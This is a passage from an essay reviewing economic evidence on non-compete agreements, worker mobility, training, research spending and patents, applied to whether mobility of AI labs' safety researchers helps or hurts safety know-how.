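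Apple's case against OpenAI may show what happens when an employer has more evidence. Apple sued in July 2026, accusing OpenAI and two former Apple employees of using its secrets to develop consumer devices. It alleged that OpenAI got confidential knowledge from job candidates and kept using it after hiring them. Apple later said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

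OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November, saying that 400 people had left Apple to join it and that Apple used its own policies to make departing staff look like thieves. It also accused Apple of learning OpenAI's secrets by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denied this and said that OpenAI was already under an order to stop using its confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The dispute is about hardware, so it is only an indirect guide to safety research.

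Suits like these can discourage people from moving even when the employer loses. xAI separately sued a former employee, and a researcher has far less money for lawyers than OpenAI. But 400 people left Apple for one company, which suggests that the deterrent is weak. The legal half of premise 2 is true for Californian staff, and true after a delay for the London staff whom DeepMind restricts.

### Why the differences are useful

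Economists can compare what firms spend on training and research in places with different laws on employees joining rivals, or in one place before and after its laws change. This is the nearest substitute for an experiment in which only half the AI labs could stop their researchers from joining rivals, which nobody can run.

Comparing California with Florida would show very little, because California also has Stanford, Berkeley and most of America's venture capital, any of which could explain why its firms do more research. Economists therefore prefer to study changes in the law. Suppose, using invented figures, that research spending in Washington State rises by 10 per cent in the two years after the ban takes effect, and by 14 per cent over the same period in similar states that kept their rules. This would suggest that the ban lowered spending growth by about 4 percentage points. Washington's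 current law allows another test, which is to compare people who earn just under the pay threshold, and are free to leave, with people who earn just over it, and may not be.

The 4-point estimate is right only if research in Washington would otherwise have grown at the same pace as in the other states. But legislators may ban non-competes because a booming technology industry is short of staff, in which case research would have grown faster there anyway, or because local employers are already in decline and no longer have the influence to block the ban. Firms also had 15 months' notice of Washington's ban, and some may have changed their contracts or hiring before it took effect.

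An accidental change in the law is better evidence, and Michigan made one in 1985. Its legislators replaced the state's old competition laws and, apparently without meaning to, repealed a 1905 ban on non-competes. No industry had lobbied for the repeal, so it probably doesn't reflect what Michigan's employers needed at the time. But car-making, Michigan's largest industry, was struggling against Japanese competition in the same years, and few other states depended on car-making as heavily.

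## Do firms train and invest less where staff can leave freely

If researchers' freedom to move lowers what labs spend on safety research (conclusion A), firms in other industries should train their staff more and spend more on research where the law makes it hard to join a competitor. Economists have tested this by comparing American states that enforce non-competes with states that don't, and by following states that changed their rules. They have studied executives, software staff, recruiters and ordinary workers, but not frontier labs, whose Californian staff have always been free to leave for a rival.

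### Turning the law into a number

Economists compare states by scoring how readily each state's law enforces non-competes. Most use a score devised by the legal scholar Norman Bishara, who had argued non-compete cases in court. He asked seven questions about each state's law, such as whether an employer can enforce the clause against someone it has fired, and whether a judge may rewrite a clause that is too broad. He marked each answer from 0 to 10 and gave more weight to the questions he thought mattered most. Florida scores highest, and North Dakota, which bans non-competes in employment contracts, scores lowest. Garmaise (2011), in *Ties that Truly Bind*, used twelve yes-or-no questions with equal weight. Starr (2019), in *Consider This*, calculated the weights statistically and got almost the same scores as Bishara.

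Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, scored how enforceable non-competes were in every state for every year from 1991 to 2014. They found 73 changes, over 90 per cent of them made by judges. In 1995, for example, a Pennsylvania court refused to let an insulation company enforce a non-compete against a man it had fired for poor performance, but said that employers could sometimes enforce one against a person they had dismissed. Pennsylvania's score on that question rose from 4 to 7.

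Economists find legal changes made by judges useful because a judge settling a single dispute is less likely than a legislature to be responding to the state's economy. Johnson and colleagues tested whether 20 measures of a state's politics and economy predicted its legal changes. Only two had a detectable link, about as many as chance would produce.

The scores rate the rules, not how often they matter. A state may let employers enforce non-competes against people they have fired, but this affects few workers if employers rarely fire anyone who signed one. California and North Dakota also score far below every other state, so a comparison between states may largely compare California with everywhere else.

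### Whether the law keeps people in their jobs

Non-competes can protect a firm's spending on its staff only if they affect how often people leave. In July 2015, Hawaii banned new non-competes, but only at software and information technology businesses. The ban was a good test because *Locked In* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) could compare software firms in Hawaii both with other Hawaiian industries and with software firms in other states.

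Using both comparisons prevents a boom across Hawaii or a national software boom from distorting the estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that pay for new hires rose by 10 per cent in Hawaiian software and 4 per cent in Hawaii's other industries, while in other states it rose by 5 per cent in software and 3 per cent in other industries. Software pay grew 6 percentage points faster than other pay in Hawaii but only 2 points faster in other states, so the estimated effect of the ban is 4 points.

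Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the ban raised the share of software staff leaving their jobs each quarter by about 11 per cent, and the pay of new hires by 4.2 per cent. Average pay for all software staff rose by only 0.7 per cent, since the ban left existing contracts alone. New hires' pay gain was 5.5 per cent in the first year and 1.7 per cent in the following nine months, so part of it may have been temporary. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from one small state, where a few large employers could have moved the averages for other reasons. Balasubramanian and colleagues also ran the same calculation for places without a ban, and their result held up in the comparison.

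Johnson and colleagues studied the whole American workforce. They found that average pay falls by about 2 per cent when a state goes from a quarter to three-quarters of the way up the ranking for strict enforcement of non-competes. Tighter rules in one state also affected pay just across the border, where the law had not changed. They think strict enforcement reduces the number of job offers in an area, even for people who never signed a non-compete. They estimated that a nationwide ban would raise average pay by between 3.5 and 13.7 per cent, but this goes well beyond their evidence, because most of the legal changes they studied were small.

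Their study also shows that non-competes can make it harder for workers to use a rival's offer to get a raise, as a researcher might. In states that rarely enforce non-competes, workers' pay reflected the best job market since they were hired, because they could use offers made in good years. In states that enforce them strictly, pay mostly reflected the market when workers started.

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in *Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr. Two finance firms made about 14,000 short-term job offers to freelance recruiters, with non-competes included in a random subset of the contracts. Recruiters without a non-compete were 36 to 52 per cent more likely to move between competing employers and earned 12 to 17 per cent more from the two firms. The researchers also looked for leaks of the firms' secrets and found none. This weakens the common argument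 that firms need non-competes to protect their secrets, but every contract also had a confidentiality clause, and freelance recruiters have far less information that competitors would want than researchers who study deception in AI models.

### Training

Starr provides the most direct support for conclusion A. Using a large US government survey, he tested whether the difference in training between occupations where non-competes are common and other occupations was larger in states that enforce the clauses. Average enforcement was associated with 14 per cent more training than no enforcement. If 20 in every 100 workers would otherwise have received training, about 23 would receive it. Employers paid for most of the extra training, which usually taught new skills or improved existing ones.

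Wages were 4 per cent lower under average enforcement, despite the training. Starr's comparison also relies on differences between states, not on changes in the law, so it would be misleading if firms in states that enforce non-competes had some other reason to train workers in those occupations.

Another reason for caution is that some employers may train people to make a non-compete valid, rather than because they expect them to stay. Some states enforce a non-compete only if the worker gets something in return for signing, such as training, a raise or a promotion. In an earlier draft, *Consider This*, Starr (2015) found that these laws weakened enforcement yet increased training and pay.

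It also matters when workers learn of a non-compete. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed 11,505 workers for *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (2021) and estimated that 18 per cent had a non-compete. The share was about 26 per cent in technical, manufacturing and information industries. Roughly a third of workers with a non-compete first saw it after accepting the job, and only a tenth negotiated over it.

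Workers who knew about a noncompete clause before accepting the job earned about 10 per cent more than similar workers without one, and were about 11 per cent more likely to have had training in the past year. Those who learned of it later had neither advantage. This fits the idea that people demand something in return when they can still refuse, but employers who are open about their contracts may also be better in other ways.

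Gopal, Li and Rawling (2026), in *Do Non-Compete Agreements Help or Hurt Workers*, partly addressed this problem by following the same Americans, then mostly in their thirties, from job to job. Signing a non-compete raised pay by about 10 per cent at first, but the gain fell to 5 per cent after six years. Signers also stayed in their jobs about 6 per cent longer, but they did not receive more formal training. Among higher-paid workers the pay gain was larger and lasted, and Gopal and colleagues concluded that employers were probably teaching these workers informally on the job.

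If non-competes lead firms to teach workers more on the job, that would matter for safety research, where most learning happens on projects and not in courses. But Gopal and colleagues inferred the teaching from workers' higher pay. The pay may also be higher because firms ask for non-competes from people they already plan to promote or trust with valuable information. When Gopal and colleagues compared the same workers' pay in periods with and without a non-compete, it was only slightly more than 5 per cent higher with one.

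People who sign non-competes earn more, even though stricter enforcement lowers pay. An employer may pay extra to get a signature, while strict enforcement lowers the pay of everyone who would have received more offers without it, including people who signed nothing.

Long-run evidence from technology workers gives less support to the idea that firms use non-competes to invest in their staff. Balasubramanian and colleagues followed workers in 30 states from 1991 to 2008. Those who began a technology job in a state with average enforcement earned 4.6 per cent less over the next eight years than similar workers in a state with no enforcement, and held 8 per cent fewer jobs. They started on lower pay and, unlike the trainees in Becker's theory, did not catch up.

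### What workers stop learning

Non-competes may also discourage workers from improving their own skills. Suppose the deception researcher could spend a year of evenings studying new ways to examine a model's internal workings. The researcher values those evenings at $30,000, and the skill would make their work worth $50,000 more at any lab. If the researcher is free to leave, rival offers will raise their pay by the full $50,000, so the study is worthwhile. If a non-compete keeps rivals away, the lab might offer a raise of only $25,000, which is less than the evenings are worth to the researcher. The lab could promise a bigger reward for studying, but it can't easily tell how hard the researcher has worked.

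Freedom to leave therefore gives firms less reason to train workers and workers more reason to learn. *Optimal Enforcement Of Noncompete Covenants* models both incentives and the spread of knowledge between firms to determine how strictly a state should enforce noncompetes. The balance depends on how much the firm and the worker each contribute to the worker's skill.

Garmaise concluded that, for senior executives, the worker's incentive to build skills matters more than the firm's. He studied large American companies before and after three states changed their laws. Florida made non-competes easier to enforce in 1996, while Texas made them harder to enforce in 1994 and Louisiana did so briefly from 2001. Where enforcement was stricter, executives stayed longer and earned less, and more of their pay came as salary. Firms also spent less on buildings and equipment per employee. Garmaise's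 explanation is that stricter enforcement gave firms more reason to develop their managers but gave managers less reason to develop themselves.

This test is indirect, because Garmaise used managers' pay and their firms' spending to infer what the managers learned. Starr looked directly at training that workers paid for themselves and found no relationship with enforcement. The two results concern different kinds of learning, though. A survey can count the courses people pay for, but it doesn't capture an executive who stops keeping up with the industry, and it probably wouldn't capture a researcher's evenings of study either.

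### Research and capital spending

*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) conflicts with Garmaise's finding that firms invest less. Two other studies help explain the conflict. *A Spanner in the Works* (Kannan, Pinheiro and Turtle, 2022) covers states whose courts adopted the reasoning behind the PepsiCo order, which lets a judge bar someone from a new job to protect secrets. *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts* (Shi, 2023) covers the contracts of 12,679 executives at 2,157 listed companies between 1992 and 2015.

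| Study | Legal difference | What happened where moving was harder |
|---|---|---|
| Garmaise | Changes in Texas, Florida and Louisiana | Capital spending per employee fell |
| Jeffers | Changes in several states, mostly by courts | Investment in physical capital rose at established firms that rely on knowledge workers |
| Kannan and colleagues | Courts' adoption of the PepsiCo reasoning | Capital spending rose by 3.5 per cent, but research spending did not rise |
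| Shi | Executives' own contracts, and enforcement in their state | Spending on research and other intangibles rose, but physical investment did not |

Part of the conflict between Garmaise and Jeffers may come from how they measured investment, so they could both be right. Garmaise divided capital spending by the number of employees, while Jeffers looked at the rate at which firms added to their capital. Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff spends $100 million a year on equipment. After its state tightens the law, fewer people leave, so the staff grows to 1,100 and spending rises to $105 million. Total investment has risen by 5 per cent, but investment per employee has fallen from $100,000 to about $95,500.

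Garmaise and Jeffers also studied different people. Garmaise focused on a few top managers, whose effort may determine how well a company uses its equipment. Jeffers used LinkedIn records of employees in many jobs and found that departures fell most in knowledge-intensive occupations. A firm that expects its engineers to stay may be more willing to buy the machines they work with.

Kannan and colleagues suggest another reason for the extra equipment. In their model, laws that restrict movement make replacing staff more expensive, so firms use more machines and fewer people. Capital per worker rose by 5.5 per cent after the courts' change. If firms bought more equipment for this reason, the increase does not mean that they invested more in their employees' knowledge.

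For conclusion A, spending on research matters more than spending on buildings, but the evidence on research is thin. Shi found that firms invested more in intangibles when more of their executives had non-competes. In a state that enforces the clauses as strictly as Florida, moving from no executives having one to all of them having one would raise a firm's annual investment from about 13.8 to about 15.5 per cent of its intangible capital. But Shi counted 30 per cent of general overheads as intangible investment, along with research, so some of the increase could be advertising or management costs. Firms also choose which executives' contracts include the clause, and a firm planning an expensive research programme may ask for more of them. Kannan and colleagues instead studied a change that courts imposed on firms, and found no increase in research.

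A firm could also keep its research budget the same but fund different projects. Conti (2014), in *Do Non-Competition Agreements Lead Firms to Pursue Risky R&D Projects?*, used the Texas and Florida changes and found that firms took on riskier research where enforcement was stricter, with patents more likely to be either breakthroughs or failures. A breakthrough is worth more to a firm that can keep the people who made it, while a modest improvement gives rivals less reason to poach staff.

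In safety research, looking for new ways to control AI is riskier than refining an existing technique, so a lab worried about departures might keep its safety budget but avoid exploratory projects. However, the evidence comes from two states and covers only research that led to a patent. Conti's reasoning also assumes that a firm loses when a competitor learns about its breakthrough, which may not be true of work to prevent catastrophes.

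But Jeffers also found that fewer new firms started up in the sectors where departures fell, presumably because some people who would have left to start a company stayed. The loss to AI safety could be large. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and a court enforcing strict non-competes might have delayed or prevented this.

### How long a non-compete should last

Shi also built a model to work out how far the law should limit non-competes. It starts from the problem Acemoglu identified, that an unknown future employer gains from training without paying for it. A non-compete addresses this by letting the lab demand payment for releasing a researcher who wants to leave. The new employer will provide the money because it doesn't want to wait for the non-compete to expire. Shi cites Mark Hurd, the former chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, whose new employer, Oracle, paid $14 million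 in 2010 to settle his non-compete.

The prospect of such payments gives the firm more reason to invest in its staff. But the firm doesn't know how much a new employer would gain from hiring a worker, so it has to set one price for everyone. Some workers who would be more productive elsewhere stay because the new employer would gain less than the price.

Suppose a worker would be θ times as productive at a new firm. Without a noncompete clause, the worker moves whenever θ is above 1. With one, the current firm sets the price of releasing the worker so that the worker moves only if θ is above α/(α − 1), where α is larger when much better matches are rarer. Shi estimates that α is 6.3, so the worker moves only if the new job would make them at least about 19 per cent more productive. This blocks about two-thirds of moves to better jobs.

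The firm chooses a non-compete just long enough to support that price. If future earnings lose 10.8 per cent of their value for each year of delay, as Shi estimates, a delay of about 19 months cancels out a 19 per cent gain in productivity. That length matches the average in the executives' contracts because Shi fitted the model to it.

The firm and the worker can both be content with this arrangement because the firm can offer higher starting pay. Executives with non-competes did start on about 13 per cent more, or $130,000, although their pay then grew more slowly. The new employer loses, but neither the firm nor the worker has reason to care about that. Shi therefore concludes that firms choose non-competes that are too long even when workers sign them willingly.

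Shi estimates that the best limit on non-competes is about six weeks, which is close to a ban. In a state that enforces them as strictly as Florida, a complete ban would lower the investment rate by about 1.2 percentage points but raise total welfare by 2.25 per cent. People moving to better jobs would add 1.55 points to welfare, and avoiding the legal costs of the clauses would add about 0.87, while lower investment would subtract only 0.16. So firms do invest less when people can leave, as conclusion A predicts, but society still gains overall.

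The six-week limit is fairly robust to some of Shi's assumptions. The best limit would still be only three months if non-competes either encouraged nearly three times as much extra investment or prevented half as many moves. It would rise to about ten months if the aim were the best long-run outcome, ignoring gains made on the way there.

Shi's welfare calculation counts what firms and workers gain from investment, but not what the public gains when a company avoids an accident, which is central to AI safety. The loss from lower investment would have to be about 15 times as large to cancel the benefits of a ban on noncompetes. That seems unlikely for investment in ordinary executive skills, but could be more plausible for research that protects the public from a catastrophe. However, the public also benefits more when a researcher takes a good safety method to a second lab, so counting the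 public benefit doesn't clearly favour keeping researchers in place.

### Which findings fit safety researchers

Frontier labs employ perhaps a few hundred safety specialists, which is too few for a before-and-after study of a change in the law. If there were 300 and 15 per cent changed employer each year, a change that raised departures by 10 per cent would add four or five to the usual 45, but the number would vary by about six from year to year by chance alone. Evidence about whether the law affects safety researchers will therefore have to come mainly from other workers.

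Some of that evidence should apply well to AI researchers. Software staff, executives and freelance recruiters all moved more when non-competes were absent or weaker, and nothing suggests that researchers with several competing employers would behave differently. The findings on pay also partly apply, since AI researchers have had unusually good outside offers. But the size of the effect on average American pay is a poor guide to the effect on theirs, because most American workers look for jobs close to home, while a safety researcher may consider both San Francisco and London.

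The training results are harder to apply to safety researchers. Starr's 14 per cent comes mostly from people in ordinary jobs, who could not afford to pay for their own training and who learned in courses that a survey could count. Safety researchers are far better paid and learn mainly on real projects. Gopal and colleagues' evidence on informal learning is closer to their situation but less direct.

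Results about buildings and machinery may be the least useful for this question. A lab's main capital expense is computing power. Even if Jeffers's result held for AI, and a lab with fewer departures bought more chips, it might not use any of the extra chips for safety research.

The executives in Shi's data are the closest match in pay, starting on around $1 million. Shi thought similar forces probably apply to other highly skilled workers but warned against applying the numbers too freely. An executive mostly takes judgement and contacts to a new employer, whereas the deception researcher can also take a method, so the first lab may have more to lose. Labs can still use terms less restrictive than a non-compete, which Starr's 2026 review of the research found often seem to protect firms well enough.

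None of these studies separately examines research that benefits a firm when its competitors learn it. Firms in most industries gain little from a better-informed rival, so any fall in spending the studies show comes from a setting where premise 4 is usually true. The results are therefore more relevant to training methods that improve a lab's products than to work on loss of control.

With those limits in mind, Kannan and colleagues' result suggests that mobility may not reduce research spending at all, while Shi's suggests a reduction of about 11 per cent, from 15.5 to 13.8. If labs cut their safety research by that much, the formula from the two-lab example implies that conclusion B would be false if departing researchers carried more than about an eighth of each lab's safety know-how to the other. Each lab would then still have more safety know-how than if nobody could move.

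## Does knowledge spread further where staff can leave freely

Premise 5 is a comparison between the know-how that labs never produce because their researchers can leave and the know-how that departing researchers bring to rivals. Listed companies publish what they spend on research, but nobody records how much of a firm's knowledge came from elsewhere. Economists have looked for signs of knowledge moving between firms in job changes, start-ups and patents.

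### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the 1970s the American computer industry had two main centres, Silicon Valley and the towns along Route 128, a ring road outside Boston. By the end of the 1980s Silicon Valley was well ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied both regions, attributed this to culture. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs every few years and took what they knew with them, while engineers around Boston expected to spend their careers at one firm.

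Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that the law had shaped the culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not. According to figures Gilson cited, semiconductor engineers with patents changed jobs within Silicon Valley eight times as often as similar engineers did around Route 128. Former Hewlett-Packard executives alone founded 18 companies between 1974 and 1984.

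Gilson also explained why firms would not arrive at free movement by themselves. Each would like to hire its neighbours' staff and keep its own, and a firm that let its staff leave freely while its neighbours did not would lose know-how and get none back. In the early years, Silicon Valley's employers did sue people who left, and they accepted job-hopping only when the suits failed. California had adopted its rule in 1872, so the computer firms never had to agree to it. The San Francisco Fed has likewise written that job-hopping may make a region more inventive while working against individual firms. Frontier labs in California may also be better off as a group under this rule, even though each would like to escape it.

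Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used a monthly government survey to test whether Californians changed employers more often. Among college-educated men in the computer industry, those in Silicon Valley did so more often than those in computer clusters in other states. California's other computer clusters had rates similar to Silicon Valley's, so the cause was probably statewide, such as a state law. But Californians in other industries moved no more often than people elsewhere, although the same law covered them.

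Fallick and colleagues thought that job-hopping benefited the computer industry because many firms were competing to make the best version of each component and nobody knew who would win. When one firm got ahead, staff could join it quickly, and this gain outweighed the loss of training that firms stopped providing. They doubted that the same was true in most industries. Frontier labs also compete without knowing which method will win, but each builds a whole model rather than one component of a shared machine.

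According to a Cato Institute article, a man in California's computer industry was 56 per cent more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. Both groups live under the same law, however, so the figure is better evidence about the industry than about non-competes.

Barnett and Sichelman (2020), law professors who think courts should keep enforcing reasonable non-competes, dispute most of this history. California's ban had more exceptions in the 1980s than it has now, and Massachusetts judges enforced non-competes only to protect an employer's trade secrets, confidential information or goodwill. Engineers around Boston changed jobs too, and at 22 Massachusetts computer firms studied between 1965 and 1975, half the products came directly from technology at previous employers.

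In their view, Boston fell behind because its firms had bet on minicomputers, mid-sized machines for technical and industrial customers, shortly before the personal computer took over. Boston later recovered, and in 2015 New England's biotechnology firms raised $10.6 billion from outside investors, compared with $6.5 billion in the San Francisco Bay Area.

One of their figures fits conclusion A. In all but one year from 1987 to 2011, businesses in Massachusetts spent a larger share of their state's output on research than businesses in California did. But the two states have different industries, and a difference between two regions has too many possible explanations to settle premise 5 either way. Gilson also warned that other states might not repeat California's success by copying its law.

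### Inventors and start-ups

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, studied the accidental change in Michigan's law in 1985. They followed 98,468 inventors through patents from 1963 to 2006 and counted a job change whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They found 27,478 job changes.

After Michigan began enforcing non-competes, its rate of job changes rose from 7.18 to 8.98 per cent. In states that still didn't enforce them, the rate rose from 7.95 to 10.80 per cent. Michigan's rate would have reached about 9.75 per cent if it had grown in the same proportion, so the new law appears to have prevented about 8 per cent of moves. The reduction was largest among inventors with firm-specific skills and those who specialised in a narrow field. Narrow specialists have few possible employers that don't compete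 with their current one, and the same is true of researchers who study deception in AI models.

Barnett and Sichelman found a serious problem with this result. Michigan's new law did not apply to non-competes signed before 1985, so employers needed new signatures. The effect should have grown slowly, but Marx and colleagues found that it was strongest in the first few years and then faded. The gap amounts to only 100 to 200 moves a year, and something else may explain much of it, although Marx and colleagues allowed for changes in the car industry. Evidence from Hawaii and freelance recruiters also shows that non-competes keep people in their jobs, so the Michigan result is probably right about the direction of the effect but less reliable about its size.

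Fewer job moves mean fewer people carrying know-how between firms, but Marx and colleagues did not test whether less know-how was used as a result. Samila and Sorenson's *Noncompete Covenants* (2011) came closer to testing this, using data on patents, start-ups and jobs in American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002. When more venture capital reached an area, all three rose, and they rose more in states that restricted non-competes.

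Investors may have picked areas that were about to do well. To address this, Samila and Sorenson used the investment returns of endowments, the funds that support universities and similar institutions. After a good year, endowments have more to put into venture capital, whether or not local start-ups have become more promising.

The weak point is the division of states into two groups by how strongly they enforce noncompete agreements. Barnett and Sichelman showed that the weak-enforcement group included Connecticut and Washington, which were the fourth and eighth strictest states in 1991 on Bishara's scores. Sorenson responded by rerunning an earlier study of biotechnology start-ups that had used the same two groups. The results were similar, and sometimes stronger, with Bishara's scores or with only California and North Dakota counted as weak. But much of the effect then came from California,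 which has many other advantages for start-ups.

### Patents after the law changed

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) set out to answer these objections in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*. They used the scores of each state's law from the earlier study of American pay, which two of them had worked on. They compared 15 states where the law changed with 11 where it never did, from four years before each change to ten years after.

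They left out California and Washington because patenting there grew so fast in the 1990s that no other state made a fair comparison, and Vermont because its trend was also extreme. Including these states made the estimated effect, if anything, larger.

A typical tightening moved a state by 8 points on a 100-point scale and reduced its patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by 16 to 18 per cent. The fall built up over ten years. Groundbreaking patents fell by more than others, and patents from start-ups fell by about twice as much as those from other firms. The estimates were negative in ten of the 15 states and close to zero in three.

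Johnson and colleagues also looked at listed companies, which report what they spend. After a typical tightening, which made it harder for staff to leave, research spending rose by 10.4 per cent relative to the companies' assets, but their patents fell by 26.8 per cent. The rise in spending supports conclusion A, and the fall in patents counts against premise 5. If the effects are equally large in reverse, a typical loosening would cut research spending by about 9 per cent and raise patents by about 37 per cent.

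The study also looked at whole fields of technology, to test whether inventions had simply moved to other states. Fields with many inventors in states that tightened their laws lost patents nationwide. If every state tightened its law by the typical amount, patents in an average field would fall by 23 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in a state that acted alone. Firms in other states seem to have lost ideas they would otherwise have built on.

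Reinmuth and Rockall reached a similar result using a different source on legal changes. In their work, which includes the paper *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (2023), patents fell by about 14 per cent within five years of a typical tightening of the law. The fall was 32 per cent in young fields of technology and 13 per cent in older ones. Safety research is a young field, so the larger figure may be more relevant.

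In a 2025 *Journal of Corporate Finance* study, Zhaozhao He also found fewer and less valuable patents under stricter enforcement, using another list of legal changes. Johnson and colleagues revised their paper in January 2026 and kept their conclusions.

All three teams found that patents fell, but they disagree about why. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a typical tightening reduced inventors' job changes by only 3.5 per cent, which looks too small to explain a fall of 16 to 18 per cent in patents. Reinmuth and Rockall estimate that job changes fell by 31 per cent. Johnson and colleagues also found that new establishments in innovative industries fell by 3.1 per cent and the jobs they created fell by 7 per cent, while Reinmuth and Rockall found little change in the number of new businesses.

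Some of the loss may have causes other than know-how moving less between firms. Inventors who cannot leave have less reason to improve their skills, and a start-up with a good idea may be unable to hire quickly enough to develop it. Both would reduce the number of patents without affecting how far a method spreads once it is invented.

### Whether firms were keeping secrets instead

Patenting an invention means publishing how it works. A firm whose staff are unlikely to leave may keep the invention secret instead, so it could file fewer patents while its know-how stays the same. This is the main reason to doubt that patents measure innovation here. Kang and Lee (2022) found that firms in California adjusted their use of patents and secrecy after the state's enforcement of non-competes weakened.

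Johnson and colleagues tried two ways of ruling this out. One was to look at makers of drugs and medical devices, which patent nearly everything because competitors can easily copy a product once it is on sale. Patents fell in those industries too, although chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in twelve.

They also checked whether listed companies became more likely to mention trade secrets in their annual reports, and found almost no change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 87 per cent of the companies in the test already mentioned trade secrets, and the measure would not change if those companies kept more inventions secret.

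Reinmuth and Rockall reasoned that a firm can hide a new manufacturing process more easily than a new product. If firms were turning to secrecy, patents on processes should have fallen more than patents on products, but they did not. Reinmuth and Rockall also found that the productivity of listed firms fell by about 6 per cent within five years. This is probably the best reply to the objection, because a secret invention would still raise productivity. But productivity in such studies depends on sales, which can fall for many reasons besides a shortage of ideas.

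Even if the reply is right, the evidence covers only inventions that firms at least considered patenting. The deception researcher's sense of what makes a test convincing could never be patented. Reinmuth and Rockall argue that inventors also carry this sort of knowledge, including which ideas have already failed, but they can detect it only when it leads to a patent or a citation.

### Research and hiring in one model

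Liu (2023), in *Worker Mobility, Knowledge Diffusion, and Non-Compete Contracts*, built a model of economic growth that includes both research spending and the spread of knowledge. Firms in the model learn by doing research and by hiring from more productive firms. A firm keeps its knowledge when a worker leaves, so the move adds to the total knowledge held by firms.

When a researcher changes jobs, the new employer keeps part of the gain from the old employer's research, much as future employers gain from training in Acemoglu's model. Firms therefore do too little research. A non-compete lets the old employer charge for releasing the researcher, as in Shi's model. This gives firms more reason to do research, but makes hiring more expensive and discourages new firms from entering.

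Liu matched patents to US Census Bureau records of jobs and pay for about 634,000 inventors who changed employers between 1997 and 2019. Nearly half of the moves were to less productive firms. Companies that hired from a more productive firm went on to cite that firm's patents more often and became about 5 per cent more productive. Inventors who moved to less productive firms earned about 4 per cent more, so their new employers were paying them for some of the knowledge they brought.

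The evidence on non-competes comes from the contracts of 34,786 executives at listed companies. A company's research spending was about 4 per cent higher when all its executives had non-competes than when none did. An executive's rate of job changes was about 6 percentage points lower after signing one.

When the model is fitted to the data, knowledge that workers carry between firms accounts for 61 per cent of productivity growth. But when Liu removed that channel and let firms adjust, presumably in part by doing more research of their own, growth fell by only 4 per cent, from about 1.06 to 1.02 per cent a year.

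In Liu's model, the economy grows faster when courts are more likely to enforce non-competes, because the extra research adds more to growth than the reduced spread of knowledge takes away. This is the clearest support for premise 5 in any of these studies. But people in the model are best off under partial enforcement, with the old employer receiving 60 per cent of the gain from a move and the new employer 40 per cent.

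The result depends on how strongly firms' research responds to its rewards, and Liu took that number from earlier work because the data weren't sufficient to estimate it. The December 2023 draft was also unfinished. Firms in the model lose nothing when another firm improves, so the model leaves out the rivalry in premise 4, which would give labs a further reason to cut research.

Liu and Johnson and colleagues agree that non-competes raise research spending, but disagree about whether the extra research makes up for the knowledge that no longer spreads. Johnson and colleagues have the stronger evidence for ordinary industries, because they observed what happened to patents after real changes in the law, whereas Liu calculated the effect from a model.

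### Spending measured, know-how inferred

The table sorts the findings by what the researchers recorded. Each figure is for stricter enforcement or, in Liu's case, for executives with non-competes.

| What they recorded | How it changed | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Up 10.4 per cent (Johnson and colleagues); up 4 per cent (Liu) | Research spending at each firm, directly |
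| Inventors' job changes | Down 3.5 per cent (Johnson and colleagues); 8 per cent (Marx and colleagues); 31 per cent (Reinmuth and Rockall) | How many people carry know-how, but not how much they carry |
| Patents | Down 16 to 18 per cent (Johnson and colleagues); 14 per cent (Reinmuth and Rockall) | Know-how in use, mixed with firms' choices about secrecy |
| Citations of other firms' patents | Down (Reinmuth and Rockall) | Know-how that passes between firms |
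| Productivity | Down 6 per cent (Reinmuth and Rockall) | Know-how in use, mixed with everything else that affects sales |

Only research spending is measured directly. The amount of know-how in use is inferred from patents, citations and productivity, which all suggest an effect in the same direction. Citations come closest to what premise 5 describes, and they provide modest evidence. Johnson and colleagues found that patents citing other American firms fell by more than patents citing none, but over the full ten years the difference could easily be due to chance.

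For ordinary industries, then, premise 5 is probably false. Firms do somewhat less research where staff can leave, and more inventions appear anyway.

### Whether the hiring lab uses what arrives

A firm that hires an inventor usually wants inventions that it can sell or keep competitors from selling, so it has a strong reason to use what the inventor knows. A lab that hires the deception researcher may have less reason to use what the researcher knows, because deception tests take up computing time that the lab could sell or use for training, and a bad result may delay a release. The lab might put the researcher to work on its coding model instead.

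Firms often fail to learn from the people they hire. In Liu's model, a firm that hires from a more productive one catches up with it only 11 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the new hire adapts to how the firm already works. Frontier labs probably learn from their hires more often, since they are closer to one another in ability than most firms are. But a single new safety researcher may still lack the staff and authority to change how a lab tests its models.

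In the invented example, two labs each cut back from ten safety projects to eight, but each ended up with the know-how from twelve because it used everything it received from the other. If each lab uses only half of what it receives, it has the know-how from ten, the same as if nobody could move. If it uses a tenth, it has the know-how from 8.4, and conclusion B is true.

Safety know-how could in some ways spread more easily than a patented invention. A patent's owner can forbid other firms to use the invention, so an inventor who changes jobs brings the new employer related ideas but not the right to make the invention. A lab faces few such barriers to testing its models for deception if it writes its own scenarios. A researcher who cares about preventing accidents may also choose an employer that promises to use the work.

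Researchers can start a company to use know-how that no employer wants. Engineers who left Shockley Transistor in 1957 founded Fairchild Semiconductor, and Liu cites a 2014 report that traced 70 per cent of more than 130 listed technology companies in the Bay Area to Fairchild's founders and employees. But training a frontier model now takes more money than most founders can raise, so safety researchers who leave may find it easier to set up a testing company, whose advice the labs can ignore.

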